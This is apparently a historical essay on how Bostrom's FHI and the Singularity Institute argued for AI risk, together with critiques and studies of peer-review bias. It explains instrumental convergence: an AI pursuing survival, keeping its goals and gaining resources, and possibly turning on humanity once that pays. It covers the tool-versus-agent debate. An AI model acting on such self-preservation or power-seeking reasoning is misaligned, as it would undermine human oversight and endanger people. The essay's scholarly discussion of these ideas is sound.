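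The argument also depends on whether anyone can reduce the risk. Bostrom needs only "the slightest effect" on the chance of survival, but people may not know whether a given action raises or lowers that chance. He described a related difficulty in "Pascal's Mugging", a short dialogue published in *Analysis* in 2009. An unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but the reward is so large that the tiny chance of getting it seems to justify the loss. Anyone who multiplies very small probabilities by very large values is open to this kind of trick. A defender of "Astronomical Waste" can answer that the chance of extinction is not tiny, but Bostrom doesn't argue for that empirical claim in the paper.

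The paper also doesn't argue that AI is the danger. Its only reference to a technological singularity treats it as something that might help living people survive long enough to benefit. Ten years later, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom gave policy readers a smaller estimate of future lives that doesn't assume space colonization. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Readers who accept this argument still need a separate reason to worry about AI in particular.

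### The two theses in "The Superintelligent Will"

Bostrom gave part of that reason in 2012, starting, as Yudkowsky had in 2008, with the habit of picturing other minds as human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but their brains were nearly identical. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young. An AI need not care about any of these things, and its only final aim might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

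The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, in which nearly every point stands for a possible agent. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

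Someone might object that a clever enough machine would discover what is good and then want to do it. Bostrom first replied with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But he did not want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, he argued, a strong enough desire might override them, or a highly intelligent system might never acquire them. The system's design might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

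Bostrom made a similar argument about rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but argued that the man could still plan brilliantly. A machine could likewise be an excellent planner while lacking whatever faculty lets people appreciate moral reasons.

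The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost anything. Bostrom credited the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the idea in 2008. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's phrase "basic drives" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people have good reason to file their tax returns without having a drive to do it. Bostrom described five such intermediate goals and qualified each.

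| Intermediate goal | Why it helps with most final goals | A case in which it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy |
| Keeping its final goals | A later version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones | An agent may change its goals to win the trust of others |
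| Greater intelligence | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Learning is costly, and an agent may have good advisers |
| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | Developing it may cost more than it returns |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any purpose | Rivals may already have taken them |

Even a machine with a modest goal can have reason to acquire more resources. In a footnote, Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to keep checking the count, as long as doing so sacrifices nothing it values.

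The orthogonality thesis is meant to counter the assumption that a superintelligent machine would be wise and kind because it is clever. The convergence thesis is meant to counter the assumption that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be harmless. Such a machine would cooperate with people as long as doing so produced the most digits. If it later expected to produce more digits by destroying humanity, Bostrom wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

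A referee can check whether a paper's definitions are clear and whether its conclusions follow from them. The orthogonality thesis does well on this test, partly because it defines intelligence only as skill at reaching goals, which makes it hard to see why more intelligence should require any particular goal. Bostrom cautioned in a footnote that the thesis makes nearly every combination of intelligence and goals logically possible, but does not mean that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy. In the main text, he added that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values, a claim about engineering that the thesis doesn't support by itself.

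Convergence is harder to check. Bostrom claims that these intermediate goals would help with "a wide range of final goals", so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. A referee could ask how wide that range is, and Bostrom gives no method for measuring it. He says the case is strongest for what he calls a singleton, here a superintelligence without serious rivals. When several powerful agents compete, he says, strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways that people do not yet understand.

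The paper is only about what a superintelligent machine would be like, and it contains no experiments on AI systems and no forecast. No referee could say whether such machines will exist, when they might appear, or whether engineers will build them with fixed final goals. Three referees could therefore approve the paper in good conscience even if they thought superintelligence was far-fetched.

Much of the content was familiar from Yudkowsky's chapter, which Bostrom quotes. Sandberg says FHI "formalized many discussions" in the small AI safety community. In practice this meant naming the claims, defining the terms and writing down the exceptions. Philosophers who would have struggled to find the exact claim in a long chapter full of parables could now quote two numbered statements and look for counterexamples.

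### Criticism and replies

This kind of scrutiny improved Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that can do so choose to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The philosopher Brian Weatherson criticised the reasoning, and *The Philosophical Quarterly* printed Bostrom's reply in 2005. In 2011, eight years after the original paper, Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki repaired a mistake in it with "A Patch for the Simulation Argument", published in *Analysis*.

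Bostrom's views on AI also drew published replies early on. In 2003 the journal *Futures* printed "When Machines Outsmart Humans" and then his answer to its critics. His two theses of 2012 attracted critics inside and outside journals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explained his warning against picturing machines as human, but added in brackets that people will program the machine's motives. This matters because engineers don't pick a mind at random from all possible minds. Bostrom had partly anticipated the point in 2012, when he wrote that one could predict a machine's behaviour from its designers' intentions if they were competent, or from a human brain if they copied one. But the danger then depends on how well engineers can instil goals, which the orthogonality thesis does not address.

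A more fundamental objection came from Müller, who had edited the special issue in which the theses appeared. In the journal *Ratio*, Müller and Cannon (2021) set out what they took to be the standard argument for AI risk, starting from I. J. Good's description of an ultraintelligent machine. Its premises are that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon objected that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. A machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word has two meanings, and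 they argued that at least one premise is false if it has only one. They still accepted that instrumental AI could do great damage through bad design or misuse.

Bostrom's 2012 paper suggests an answer. He left reflection out of his definition because he wanted to know what a system would do, and he wrote that a system could fail demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful. A defender can therefore use instrumental intelligence in both premises, since a machine that predicts and plans far better than people could outmanoeuvre them without ever asking whether its goal is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon can reply that such a machine would not match people in every intellectual activity, because people do ask this question. The disagreement is then about whether a machine that can consider reasons for changing its goals would have to be motivated by them.

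Leonard Dung took up that question in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, published in *Analysis* in 2024, and argued that the answer is no. A machine might be able to reason well about morality without adopting moral goals, and he thought that people who tie the two together misunderstand what it means for intelligence and goals to be independent. If he is right, a clever machine with bad goals is possible, but his argument doesn't show how likely one is.

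Other critics have questioned whether superintelligence will arrive as the argument supposes, without disputing the theses. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad challenged the claim that self-improving machines would soon far surpass people. He argued that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, a single slow step can hold up all the others, physical limits eventually apply, and large increases in computing power tend to bring smaller increases in performance. These are reasons to think that the quantity Yudkowsky called *k* would fall below 1. Believers in fast growth can answer that machines would also multiply the number of researchers, which might outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whether it would is partly a question of measurement, so philosophers can't settle it alone.

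Thorstad's objection also bears on the convergence thesis. If progress is gradual, no single system is likely to pull far ahead of the others, so Bostrom's strongest case, an agent without serious competitors, becomes less probable. The objection weakens the orthogonality thesis much less, since that thesis would hold whether machines improved quickly or slowly.

J. Dmitri Gallow tried to measure the convergence that Bostrom had left vague. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. Such agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open later. Preserving desires matches an item on Bostrom's list, but Gallow found no general lean towards the other items, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the theory supports Bostrom's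 fears only weakly. Random desires are a simplification, since developers try to shape their systems' aims. This shaping could make dangerous aims rarer than in Gallow's model, or more common if it goes wrong in a consistent way.

Thorstad's and Gallow's papers both appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, an established general philosophy journal. Bostrom had once had to publish his claims in a transhumanist periodical, but by the time Thorstad and Gallow published, philosophers who thought those claims mistaken routinely discussed them.

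Christian Tarsney reached a more mixed verdict in 2025, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* He found some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But the idea may predict little in practice, because without knowing an agent's goals one often can't tell which of its options would give it more power. It is more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining complete or nearly complete power, which is close to the case Bostrom singled out in 2012. How likely any real system is to gain that much power depends on engineering and economics, which the decision theory does not cover.

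## What the Singularity Institute lacked and what it had instead

While FHI's researchers wrote for journals, the Singularity Institute made much the same case for AI risk from California, without a university's backing. Both groups were small, and they shared ideas and readers. Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, wrote the AI chapter in FHI's book. Comparing the two groups from 2005 to 2014 is therefore a reasonable way to separate Oxford's contribution from the effect of the argument itself.

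### The two organisations compared

| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Unit of Oxford's philosophy faculty | Independent American charity with its own board |
| Staff credentials | Conventional academic training, which the hiring rules demanded | No formal requirement; Yudkowsky taught himself |
| Refereed output | 40 journal papers from November 2005 to July 2007, very few of them on AI | Very few papers before September 2011, then a deliberate push |
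| Income | Mostly grants, above all from Martin's School | Mostly donations |
| Main audience | Academics, officials and insurers | Programmers, technology founders and blog readers |
| Choice of topics | Free in principle, but funders and colleagues favoured familiar subjects | Free, as long as donors kept giving |

A charity with no parent body has to set up much of what a university department inherits, such as accounts, management and hiring procedures. It also has to disclose its finances. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the institute as a scientific charity that can receive tax-deductible donations, and includes its annual tax filings from 2010 onwards. FHI was part of the university and filed no such returns, so outsiders could examine the institute's finances more easily than FHI's.

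The Singularity Institute did not obviously have less money than FHI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gives its 2009 budget as $541,080 (about £350,000 at that year's exchange rate). FHI's founding grant averaged roughly £200,000 a year, although FHI also had project money. In 2012 the institute's donations were still below $2 million a year, according to the discussion under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012). For 2014, Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* puts it in the $1 million to $5 million group of nonprofits, with a surplus of 16 per cent of revenue. Lack of money alone can't explain why the institute had so much less academic standing.

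The difference in credentials was much larger. LessWrong Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists philosophers, a neuroscientist, an economist and an astrophysicist among FHI's people, and credits Bostrom with more than 200 publications. The economist and the astrophysicist were associates with jobs elsewhere, but the list still reads like a small faculty. The page's intended readers mostly took AI risk seriously already, but the writer evidently thought the credentials were worth mentioning.

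The Singularity Institute had no grants pulling it towards other topics, as FHI had with human enhancement, but it still did not concentrate on AI. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff in February 2011, Michael Vassar, one of its leaders, was planning a panel of recognisable experts to make sense of the research literature on subjects such as diet. The institute had also spent money on apartments in Berkeley for visiting fellows.

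### Karnofsky's objections to the argument

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors. Many people had asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. On GiveWell's blog (2010), he had already said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the institute was a good place to give money. The institute, an unusual organisation with no university, had persuaded him that the question was serious, but not that it was the right group to do the work.

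He published his full assessment on 11 May 2012 on LessWrong, the forum where the institute's supporters were most likely to see it. The assessment separates objections to the institute's arguments from doubts about the institute itself.

The institute hoped to work out a theory of Friendly AI before anyone built an extremely powerful machine. Karnofsky estimated that even if it did so, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the argument, switching the machine on would still carry a more than 90 per cent chance of disaster. He explained this with a comparison to cryptography, borrowed from the LessWrong commenter Wei Dai. Cryptographers sometimes prove a system secure and then find a mistake in the proof, or discover that they had defined "secure" wrongly. A machine might also have good goals and a faulty picture of the world. The institute itself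 reasoned that a small error could be fatal, and its plan did not allow for a trial run.

In making this objection, Karnofsky accepted much of the institute's case. He agreed that a very powerful machine with slightly wrong goals would probably be catastrophic, but disagreed about whether any group could get the goals right in advance.

He also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of machine. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to the user, with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can usually keep the two steps apart, so he expected that they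 could build very capable tools and then use them to study how to make an agent safe.

Karnofsky considered several replies. Some people had told him that a machine able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent, but he thought a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and stop. Others had said that a tool would need to act to gather data. He answered that it could recommend what to collect and leave the decision to people. A third reply was that someone would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals did. He thought a programmer that reckless would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of friendliness, so security measures would help more.

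The papers Karnofsky had read, some of them from Oxford, did not answer his objections. Supporters had referred him to a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon as the clearest statement of the Singularity Institute's position. That paper cites FHI's 2012 article on the dangers of an oracle, a machine that only answers questions. Karnofsky found that this article also assumed an oracle would be an agent confined in a box. If he was right, the article had this gap despite its Oxford affiliation and peer review.

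His other main objection was that the institute's scenario depended on many things happening together. Specialised software might become so powerful before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be obsolete. Friendliness might also turn out to be inseparable from competence, since programmers already judged Siri's intelligence by how helpful it was. He put the chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant above 90 per cent. He gave no calculation for either of his 90 per cent figures, which are as much personal judgments as the forecasts he was criticising.

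Karnofsky mentioned some better-known doubts, such as whether a superintelligence would attack people when it could negotiate with them. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been his only objections.

### His doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky explained that he could judge most charities by whether they repeated something that had worked before. The Singularity Institute was attempting something new, so he had to give a lot of weight to the competence of its people. Readers who can't check the work similarly rely on what they know about those doing it.

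Karnofsky thought the institute would have won more impressive endorsements if it had argued such important claims well. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had seen no public statement from either endorsing the institute's specific views, and after watching them speak he suspected that both disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to look to transparency and strong institutions for safety.

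Karnofsky also complained that the institute avoided testing itself against standards that outsiders would recognise. Its supporters credited the staff with unusually good reasoning, and it was setting up a separate group to teach it. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of blog essays on rationality, and liked them. But he compared them to enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not show that the author can play. The staff published little for their number, and seemed to him more occupied with LessWrong posts and rationality training than with AI. The institute also lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of the budget he reported for that year.

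None of these complaints was about a lack of degrees or university posts. Karnofsky asked for evidence such as successful companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations and accumulated wealth. An Oxford appointment might have reassured him a little, but he was looking for any sign that competent strangers had tested the staff and been impressed. His criticism of the institute's arguments appears in both halves of his assessment because he took its failure to give clear answers to his objections as evidence about its general competence.

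Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He regarded this as a form of Pascal's Mugging, the trick Bostrom had described in 2009, and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar also rejected the argument. Karnofsky (2016) later wrote that most of the supporters he had met nevertheless relied mainly on it. In 2012 he advised donors who cared about human extinction to set money aside for the cause and wait for a better organisation.

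### The institute's reply and its turn to journals

Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and thought its complaints were generally either correct, especially about past management, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In a comment under the post, he listed what had changed since he became a research fellow there in September 2011, including a new donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and several people watching the bank accounts. He dated the theft to 2010, a year later than Karnofsky had, and said the institute had won court judgments to recover much of the money.

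He admitted that many of these measures came straight from the book *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. One reader with experience of other charities thought this was quite normal for a small group run by enthusiasts. FHI had administrative failings of its own, but it didn't have to learn basic bookkeeping from scratch.

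The formal reply followed in July. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised response, and Muehlhauser designated three texts totalling 13,940 words. In one of them, his June answer on tools, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to devise plans far beyond human understanding could be dangerous even if it only displayed them, because people could not check what following them would do. This is a serious answer for the most powerful tools, but it has less force for modest ones whose suggestions people can test. Karnofsky had raised his objection about tools on a forum, and two years later Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a university press book.

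In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser defended working on AI before other dangers, arguing that making synthetic biology safe would leave humanity to face the next dangerous technology, whereas a friendly superintelligence might protect people from all of them. When a commenter asked why governments could not simply ban dangerous research, Muehlhauser answered that nuclear weapons need rare materials and heavy equipment that inspectors can track, while AI research needs only a few computers, and nobody yet knows what dangerous code looks like. He also argued that FHI and the institute each contributed something the other did not.

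Readers liked the reply less than the critique. One compared Karnofsky's critique to an intriguing short story and Muehlhauser's reply to a dry paper, full of citations and references to future work. Karnofsky thanked the institute for its answers and added that the broader its mission, the more impressive he would expect its team to be.

By then the institute was trying to look more like an academic body. Muehlhauser wrote that more peer-reviewed publications were due in 2012 than in all previous years combined, and that he had about a dozen papers in development. He had compiled an annotated list of journals that might accept work on AI risk. Earlier publications had sometimes appeared without an author's name, so staff were putting them all into a uniform format with checked references. The institute also hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain Yudkowsky's theory of rational decision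 in a leading journal, because the theory existed only in a form that most specialists could not follow. Briggs brought some of the training and reputation that Yudkowsky lacked. The *Philosopher's Annual*, a yearly selection of the best philosophy articles, had twice chosen her papers on decision theory.

Some of the institute's readers did not want this. A LessWrong post that June was titled *Why Academic Papers Are A Terrible Discussion Forum*.

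The institute changed its name to MIRI in 2013 and put more effort into mathematics. In a conversation that October, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Muehlhauser described research workshops and small trials of grant writing. A workshop in November 2012 had led to a result in mathematical logic, which the researcher Paul Christiano was developing further. Yudkowsky planned to write up the field's unsolved problems soon, perhaps starting with a rough version on Facebook. Mathematics suited a group with few credentials, because a stranger can check a proof without knowing anything about its author. But no theorem could establish the institute's larger claim that superintelligent machines were coming.

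### What independence made possible

The institute could change much faster than a university unit. Muehlhauser, who had no management experience, arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became a research fellow in September and executive director in November. Oxford's appointment panels could hardly have allowed that. Yudkowsky could publish a new argument on the day he finished it. The exchange with Karnofsky took two months from critique to formal reply.

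Donors also left the institute free to pay for work that no research council would have recognised. Yudkowsky spent much of his time on the Sequences and wrote a popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction about a hero who reasons scientifically. Muehlhauser's supporters counted these among the institute's successes because they attracted clever people to the cause. A sceptic in the same discussion asked whether donors were funding a movement that would recruit supporters without making real progress, and received only a partial answer.

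The institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, connected it with famous speakers and wealthy people whom FHI reached less easily. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, told Karnofsky in 2011 that he valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread these ideas. Karnofsky had gone to the 2010 Summit to learn more, and he suspected that Thiel and Kurzweil backed the institute partly because of it. Such connections were a weaker form of support than agreement with the institute's views.

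The two organisations sometimes gained from each other. In the same conversation, published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google. At FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford, Looks had told developers that they "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says", even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. The remark probably spread further because a Google engineer was recommending a man without a degree at a university event. Muehlhauser's supporters later cited Looks as evidence that the institute had changed a developer's mind. But this is one man's reported view, and it does not show what he did differently afterwards.

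### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In November 2006 FHI helped to start the institute's most important outlet, Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the errors people make in reasoning and how to avoid them. According to Sandberg, it served for many years as a forum on rationality and the study of the future, and later became Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky wrote much of the Sequences there before moving them in 2009 to LessWrong, a site that grew out of the blog. The LessWrong Wiki still described FHI as an affiliate of both sites.

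In late 2008 Hanson, a professor of economics, and Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, argued as equals on the blog about whether one AI project might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it might, through rapid self-improvement. Hanson expected progress to come from many sources and to spread through the economy as firms traded with and copied one another. Yudkowsky had asserted in a 2008 book chapter that sharp jumps were likely, but a book gave nobody the chance to press him on the claim at such length.

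Readers could also join the blog's discussions. In a 2008 post called *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that a machine that only answers questions would still need goals to decide how to think. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, commented on the post, and it seemed to Karnofsky that Legg had something like a tool in mind. Karnofsky thought the discussion left the matter unresolved. His objection about tools had appeared on the blog four years before he made it, and well before it appeared in any journal, but the blog had no editor who could require an answer.

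It also produced far more text than an outsider could be expected to read. Muehlhauser wrote that before 2011, anyone who wanted the basics of AI risk in plain language could read either the Sequences, which ran to more than a million words, or Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter. A referee would have cut most of the Sequences, and their length meant that only people who were already interested would find the argument.

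### One author in three settings

Yudkowsky wrote about AI online, in FHI's 2008 book, and in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He wrote the handbook chapter, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", with Bostrom. It begins with a bank whose software seems to discriminate by race when it assesses mortgage applications, then discusses whether machines could have moral status, and ends with superintelligence. Ough says the collaboration symbolised the entry of Yudkowsky's ideas into academia.

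Different people used the three kinds of writing. Karnofsky quoted a blog post and said he had read most of the rest, which few academics would have done. Russell and Norvig's textbook and Bostrom's paper on machine goals both cite the 2008 chapter. The handbook chapter became a common reference in writing on the ethics of AI, including work by people with little interest in superintelligence.

Comparing the handbook chapter with the blog posts looks like a clean test of venue because they share an author, but the work differs too. The chapter has a famous co-author and starts from a problem that lawyers and computer scientists already recognised. The posts are longer, more combative and full of parables. The 2008 chapter comes closest to a fair comparison because it was also free online. Citations to the book are better evidence of how scholars choose a reference than of whether its publisher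 persuaded them to read it.

### Experiments with authors' names

Researchers have tested more directly how much a name matters by showing reviewers the same work with different information about who wrote it. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 Google Scholar citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports.

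Huber and colleagues tested separately how an author's name affects people's willingness to review a paper and their judgment of it. Some invitations named Smith as the corresponding author, some named Inoua, and others named nobody. Of those who replied, 38.5 per cent accepted when they saw Smith's name, against 30.7 per cent with no name and 28.5 per cent with Inoua's. To measure judgment, Huber and colleagues compared only reviewers whose invitation had named nobody. The manuscript these reviewers received named Smith, Inoua or neither.

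| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 23% | 59% |
| No name | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65% | 10% |

The gap would matter a great deal at a real journal. If an editor asked two reviewers and kept a paper only if neither recommended rejection, then at these rates the paper would survive about 60 per cent of the time under Smith's name, 27 per cent with no name and 12 per cent under Inoua's.

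But real reviewers normally see the author's name before they agree to review, and this reduced the disadvantage of being unknown. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua, the novice, judged the paper less harshly than those who accepted one without a name. With this taken into account, the novice's disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though the laureate's advantage remained large.

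Smith and Inoua worked at the same institute at Chapman University, and the experimenters deliberately kept the affiliation constant. The study therefore measures the effect of an extreme personal reputation on a single paper, not the effect of a university's name. The reviewers also knew they were taking part in a study of peer review, though not what it was testing.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, address affiliation more directly. They ran an experiment on the 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference on web search. All but a few papers received four reviews, two from reviewers who could see the authors' names and institutions and two from reviewers who could not. They used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of quality and tested what else predicted a favourable review from the reviewers who could see this information.

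Papers from the world's top 50 computer science universities had 1.58 times the odds of a favourable review compared with equally good papers from elsewhere. The figure was 1.63 for authors already famous in the field and 2.10 for authors at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 1.58 raises a 30 per cent chance of a favourable review to about 40 per cent.

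Tomkins and colleagues found almost no difference between academic and non-academic papers. The estimated multiplier for being academic was 1.07, which chance could easily explain. This complicates a simple contrast between FHI and the Singularity Institute. The reviewers seem to have rewarded prestigious employers, including companies, and not to have cared whether the employer was a university. On this evidence, a little-known university would have helped FHI much less than Oxford could. However, most of the non-academic authors probably worked for companies, so the result is weak evidence about small charities.

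The experiment has other weaknesses. Reviewers bid for papers, so those who could see the names may have picked authors whose earlier work they knew. The experiment also stopped before the final decisions. Even two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38.

Older experiments give mixed evidence on how peer review treats outsiders. In 1982 the psychologists Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented authors at invented, obscure institutions. Editors or reviewers recognized three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. The study had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under prestigious names, so some of the rejections may reflect erratic reviewing. Rebecca Blank's study of 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review*, published in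 1991, found that authors outside academia did better when referees knew who they were. Many of them may have worked at well-regarded places such as central banks, which would fit the pattern that Tomkins and colleagues found later.

Hiding names does not remove all of the effect. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that hiding them reduced bias towards prestigious authors less than the researchers had hoped, and that reviewers disagreed more when they could not see the names. In a later field experiment with 530 conference submissions, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. But the two systems agreed on only 40 per cent of the top-rated papers, and the researchers attributed part of the difference to noise.

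These results are only indirect evidence about AI risk, because the experiments concern finance, computer science and economics. No one has sent philosophers the same paper on superintelligence under the names of FHI and the Singularity Institute. Many philosophy journals hide authors' names from referees, so Oxford's name could not help directly there, though referees could still guess who wrote a paper. Software can identify 40 to 50 per cent of anonymous authors from their papers, and about 80 per cent of those with at least 100 earlier publications. Few people wrote about existential risk before 2012, so a specialist could probably have recognised Bostrom more easily than these rates suggest. By contrast, the editors of the 2008 book knew who their contributors were.

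A minor result from Huber and colleagues may be the most relevant to a strange new subject. Reviewers rated the paper's subject as more worth investigating when they saw the laureate's name than when they saw no name, while the novice's name made no significant difference. If something similar held for AI risk, a prestigious name would have helped FHI persuade referees that the topic deserved attention. Yudkowsky's obscurity would have hurt him less on that point than his supporters might suppose, but he would have had to overcome referees' doubts about the subject without the help of a prestigious name.

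## What the academic standing led to

After 2010, Bostrom wrote a bestseller and spoke at the United Nations, Cambridge got a similar centre, and FHI's income rose to about £1 million a year. Oxford's name contributed more to some of these results than to others, and AI was also improving quickly in those years.

### The conferences of 2011 to 2013

FHI held its first conference on AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, from 14 to 17 January 2011, and approached the subject through more established ones. According to FHI's programme, philosophers spent the first day on a book about the unity of consciousness. The second day covered collective, emotional and artificial intelligence, and the speakers did not turn to the future of machines until Sunday.

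In 2008, none of FHI's listed speakers had held a post in computer science. The Sunday speakers in 2011 included Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan, Moshe Looks of Google and the Oxford computer vision researcher Matthew Blaschko. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, talked about combining neuroscience with machine learning to build general AI. Bostrom spoke on how to control a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky spoke last.

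Oxford probably helped attract the professors, but it is less clear that it attracted Hassabis, who had given a similar talk five months earlier at the Singularity Institute's summit in San Francisco. FHI's advantage was that it could offer him an audience of philosophers of mind who would probably not have travelled to a conference on the singularity.

On the Monday a smaller group met at the Ashmolean Museum to discuss about 125 pages of a book Bostrom was writing. They had to read the pages beforehand and spent four sessions on the approach to an intelligence explosion, the powers of the resulting machine, the speed of the process and its likely outcome. Bostrom therefore heard objections more than three years before he published the book.

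FHI also polled the participants, as it had in 2008. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) this time reported how many people had answered (35, or about 41 per cent) and what they did. Sixteen worked in AI, robotics, computer science or engineering, and six in philosophy. Asked when a machine would be able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, respondents gave median answers of 2028 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2150 for a 90 per cent chance. Many gave substantial weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and the views of engineers and philosophers did not differ noticeably. Sandberg and Bostrom again urged caution, this time recommending "a large grain of salt".

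In his final report on FHI, Sandberg credits the institute with pioneering such surveys of experts. That is a little generous, since the 2011 report compares its results with two earlier polls, including one at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most things people can.

In December 2012 FHI hosted the AGI conference series in Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller and Sandberg organised a two-day meeting on risks immediately afterwards, according to PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* lists among its questions how computer science, mathematics and philosophy could together help estimate the effects of superintelligent machines. The events brought together people who wanted to build general AI and people who feared it. Not every observer was impressed by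 the setting, and a notice in Reason magazine, *I, For One, Welcome Our New Robot Overlords*, described the aim as preventing "a future robot uprising".

In September 2013 FHI hosted a third meeting, Philosophy and Theory of AI. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took part, and Stuart Russell gave the keynote. Russell later became one of the best-known computer scientists to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. His textbook had already cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, so he knew of the idea before the conference.

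The clearest sign of Oxford's own commitment in these years was an advertisement, with the Faculty of Philosophy's name at the top, for a three-year fellowship called "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". Sandberg (2012) passed on the details in *Oxford*, a message to the Extropian mailing list, including a salary of £29,099 to £39,107. Six years earlier, FHI had appointed nobody to work on AI.

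### Superintelligence

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and Sandberg writes that the chapter on AI was soon "getting out of hand". Bostrom found the subject much larger than he had expected, and the chapter became the whole book. An FHI study group discussed the drafts while its members wrote their own papers. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July 2014.

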